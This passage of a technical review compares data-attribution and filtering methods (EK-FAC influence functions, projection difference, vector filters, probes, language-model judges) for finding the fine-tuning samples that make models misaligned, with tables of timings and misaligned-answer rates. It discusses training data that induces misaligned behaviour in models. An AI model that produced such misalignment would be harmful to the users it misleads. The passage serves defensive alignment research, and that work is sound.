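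The experiments did not compare curvature estimates, because both gradient methods used EK-FAC. The identity appears only in a derivation of faster methods. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ contain the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters for the query and the training sample. Setting the Hessian to the identity gives

$$v^\top J_qJ_z^\top\nabla_aL(z)$$

Kowal and colleagues then replace $J_qJ_z^\top$ with the identity too, which leaves $v^\top\nabla_aL(z)$. They then replace the gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. Projecting this difference onto $v$ gives a score called projection difference. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest score, the vector filter $v^\top a(z)$.

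| Method | Time for 1,000 samples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times don't include estimating the Hessian, so the full difference is larger. Both fast methods did well when the bad samples resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. On the maths errors, which have little to do with evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. These methods make several further approximations after setting the Hessian to the identity, so their failures are weak evidence about how well gradient cosine works.

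Kowal and colleagues also tested a real dataset, OASST1, made up of volunteer-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. With only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest, the model reached the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence improved the balance between the two scores less. However, the evil scores covered a narrow range, so this test can't separate the methods as clearly as the datasets with deliberately bad samples.

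### When filtering doesn't work

Gradient scores can also do poorly on a task that looks easy. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 samples it ranked as most responsible for misalignment and retrained.

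| Method | Risky samples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely improved on random removal, even though it found many more of the risky samples. Activation similarity removed fewer risky samples than EK-FAC but halved the misaligned share, which again suggests that some bad samples matter more than others. Paulo and colleagues got much better results with EK-FAC on a similar mixture of good and bad advice. Their query contrasted good answers with bad ones, which may explain part of the difference. Correcting for curvature does not guarantee a useful filter. A language model that reads the samples can do better when the bad ones are easy to recognise.

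Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and looked for the sources of seven broader behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of documents ranked highest by EK-FAC, probes, activation methods or a language model's judgement generally worked no better than removing random documents. The main exception was the behaviour of refusing harmful requests.

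The likely reason is that no small group of documents was responsible. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing a tenth of the training set did not make the model use such phrases less. Stripping all the bold markers from the documents didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. The model also developed most of the habits to some degree after training only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned them earlier, as part of how an assistant behaves, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings them out. If that is right, a more accurate Hessian would not help, because removing any modest part of the fine-tuning data would leave the habits in place.

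Other kinds of filtering can work but need precise scores. Quirke and colleagues recommend MAGIC for tasks such as removing dangerous biological knowledge, where missing even a little of the material may matter. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to score individual tokens by their effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the highest-scoring 10% raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.
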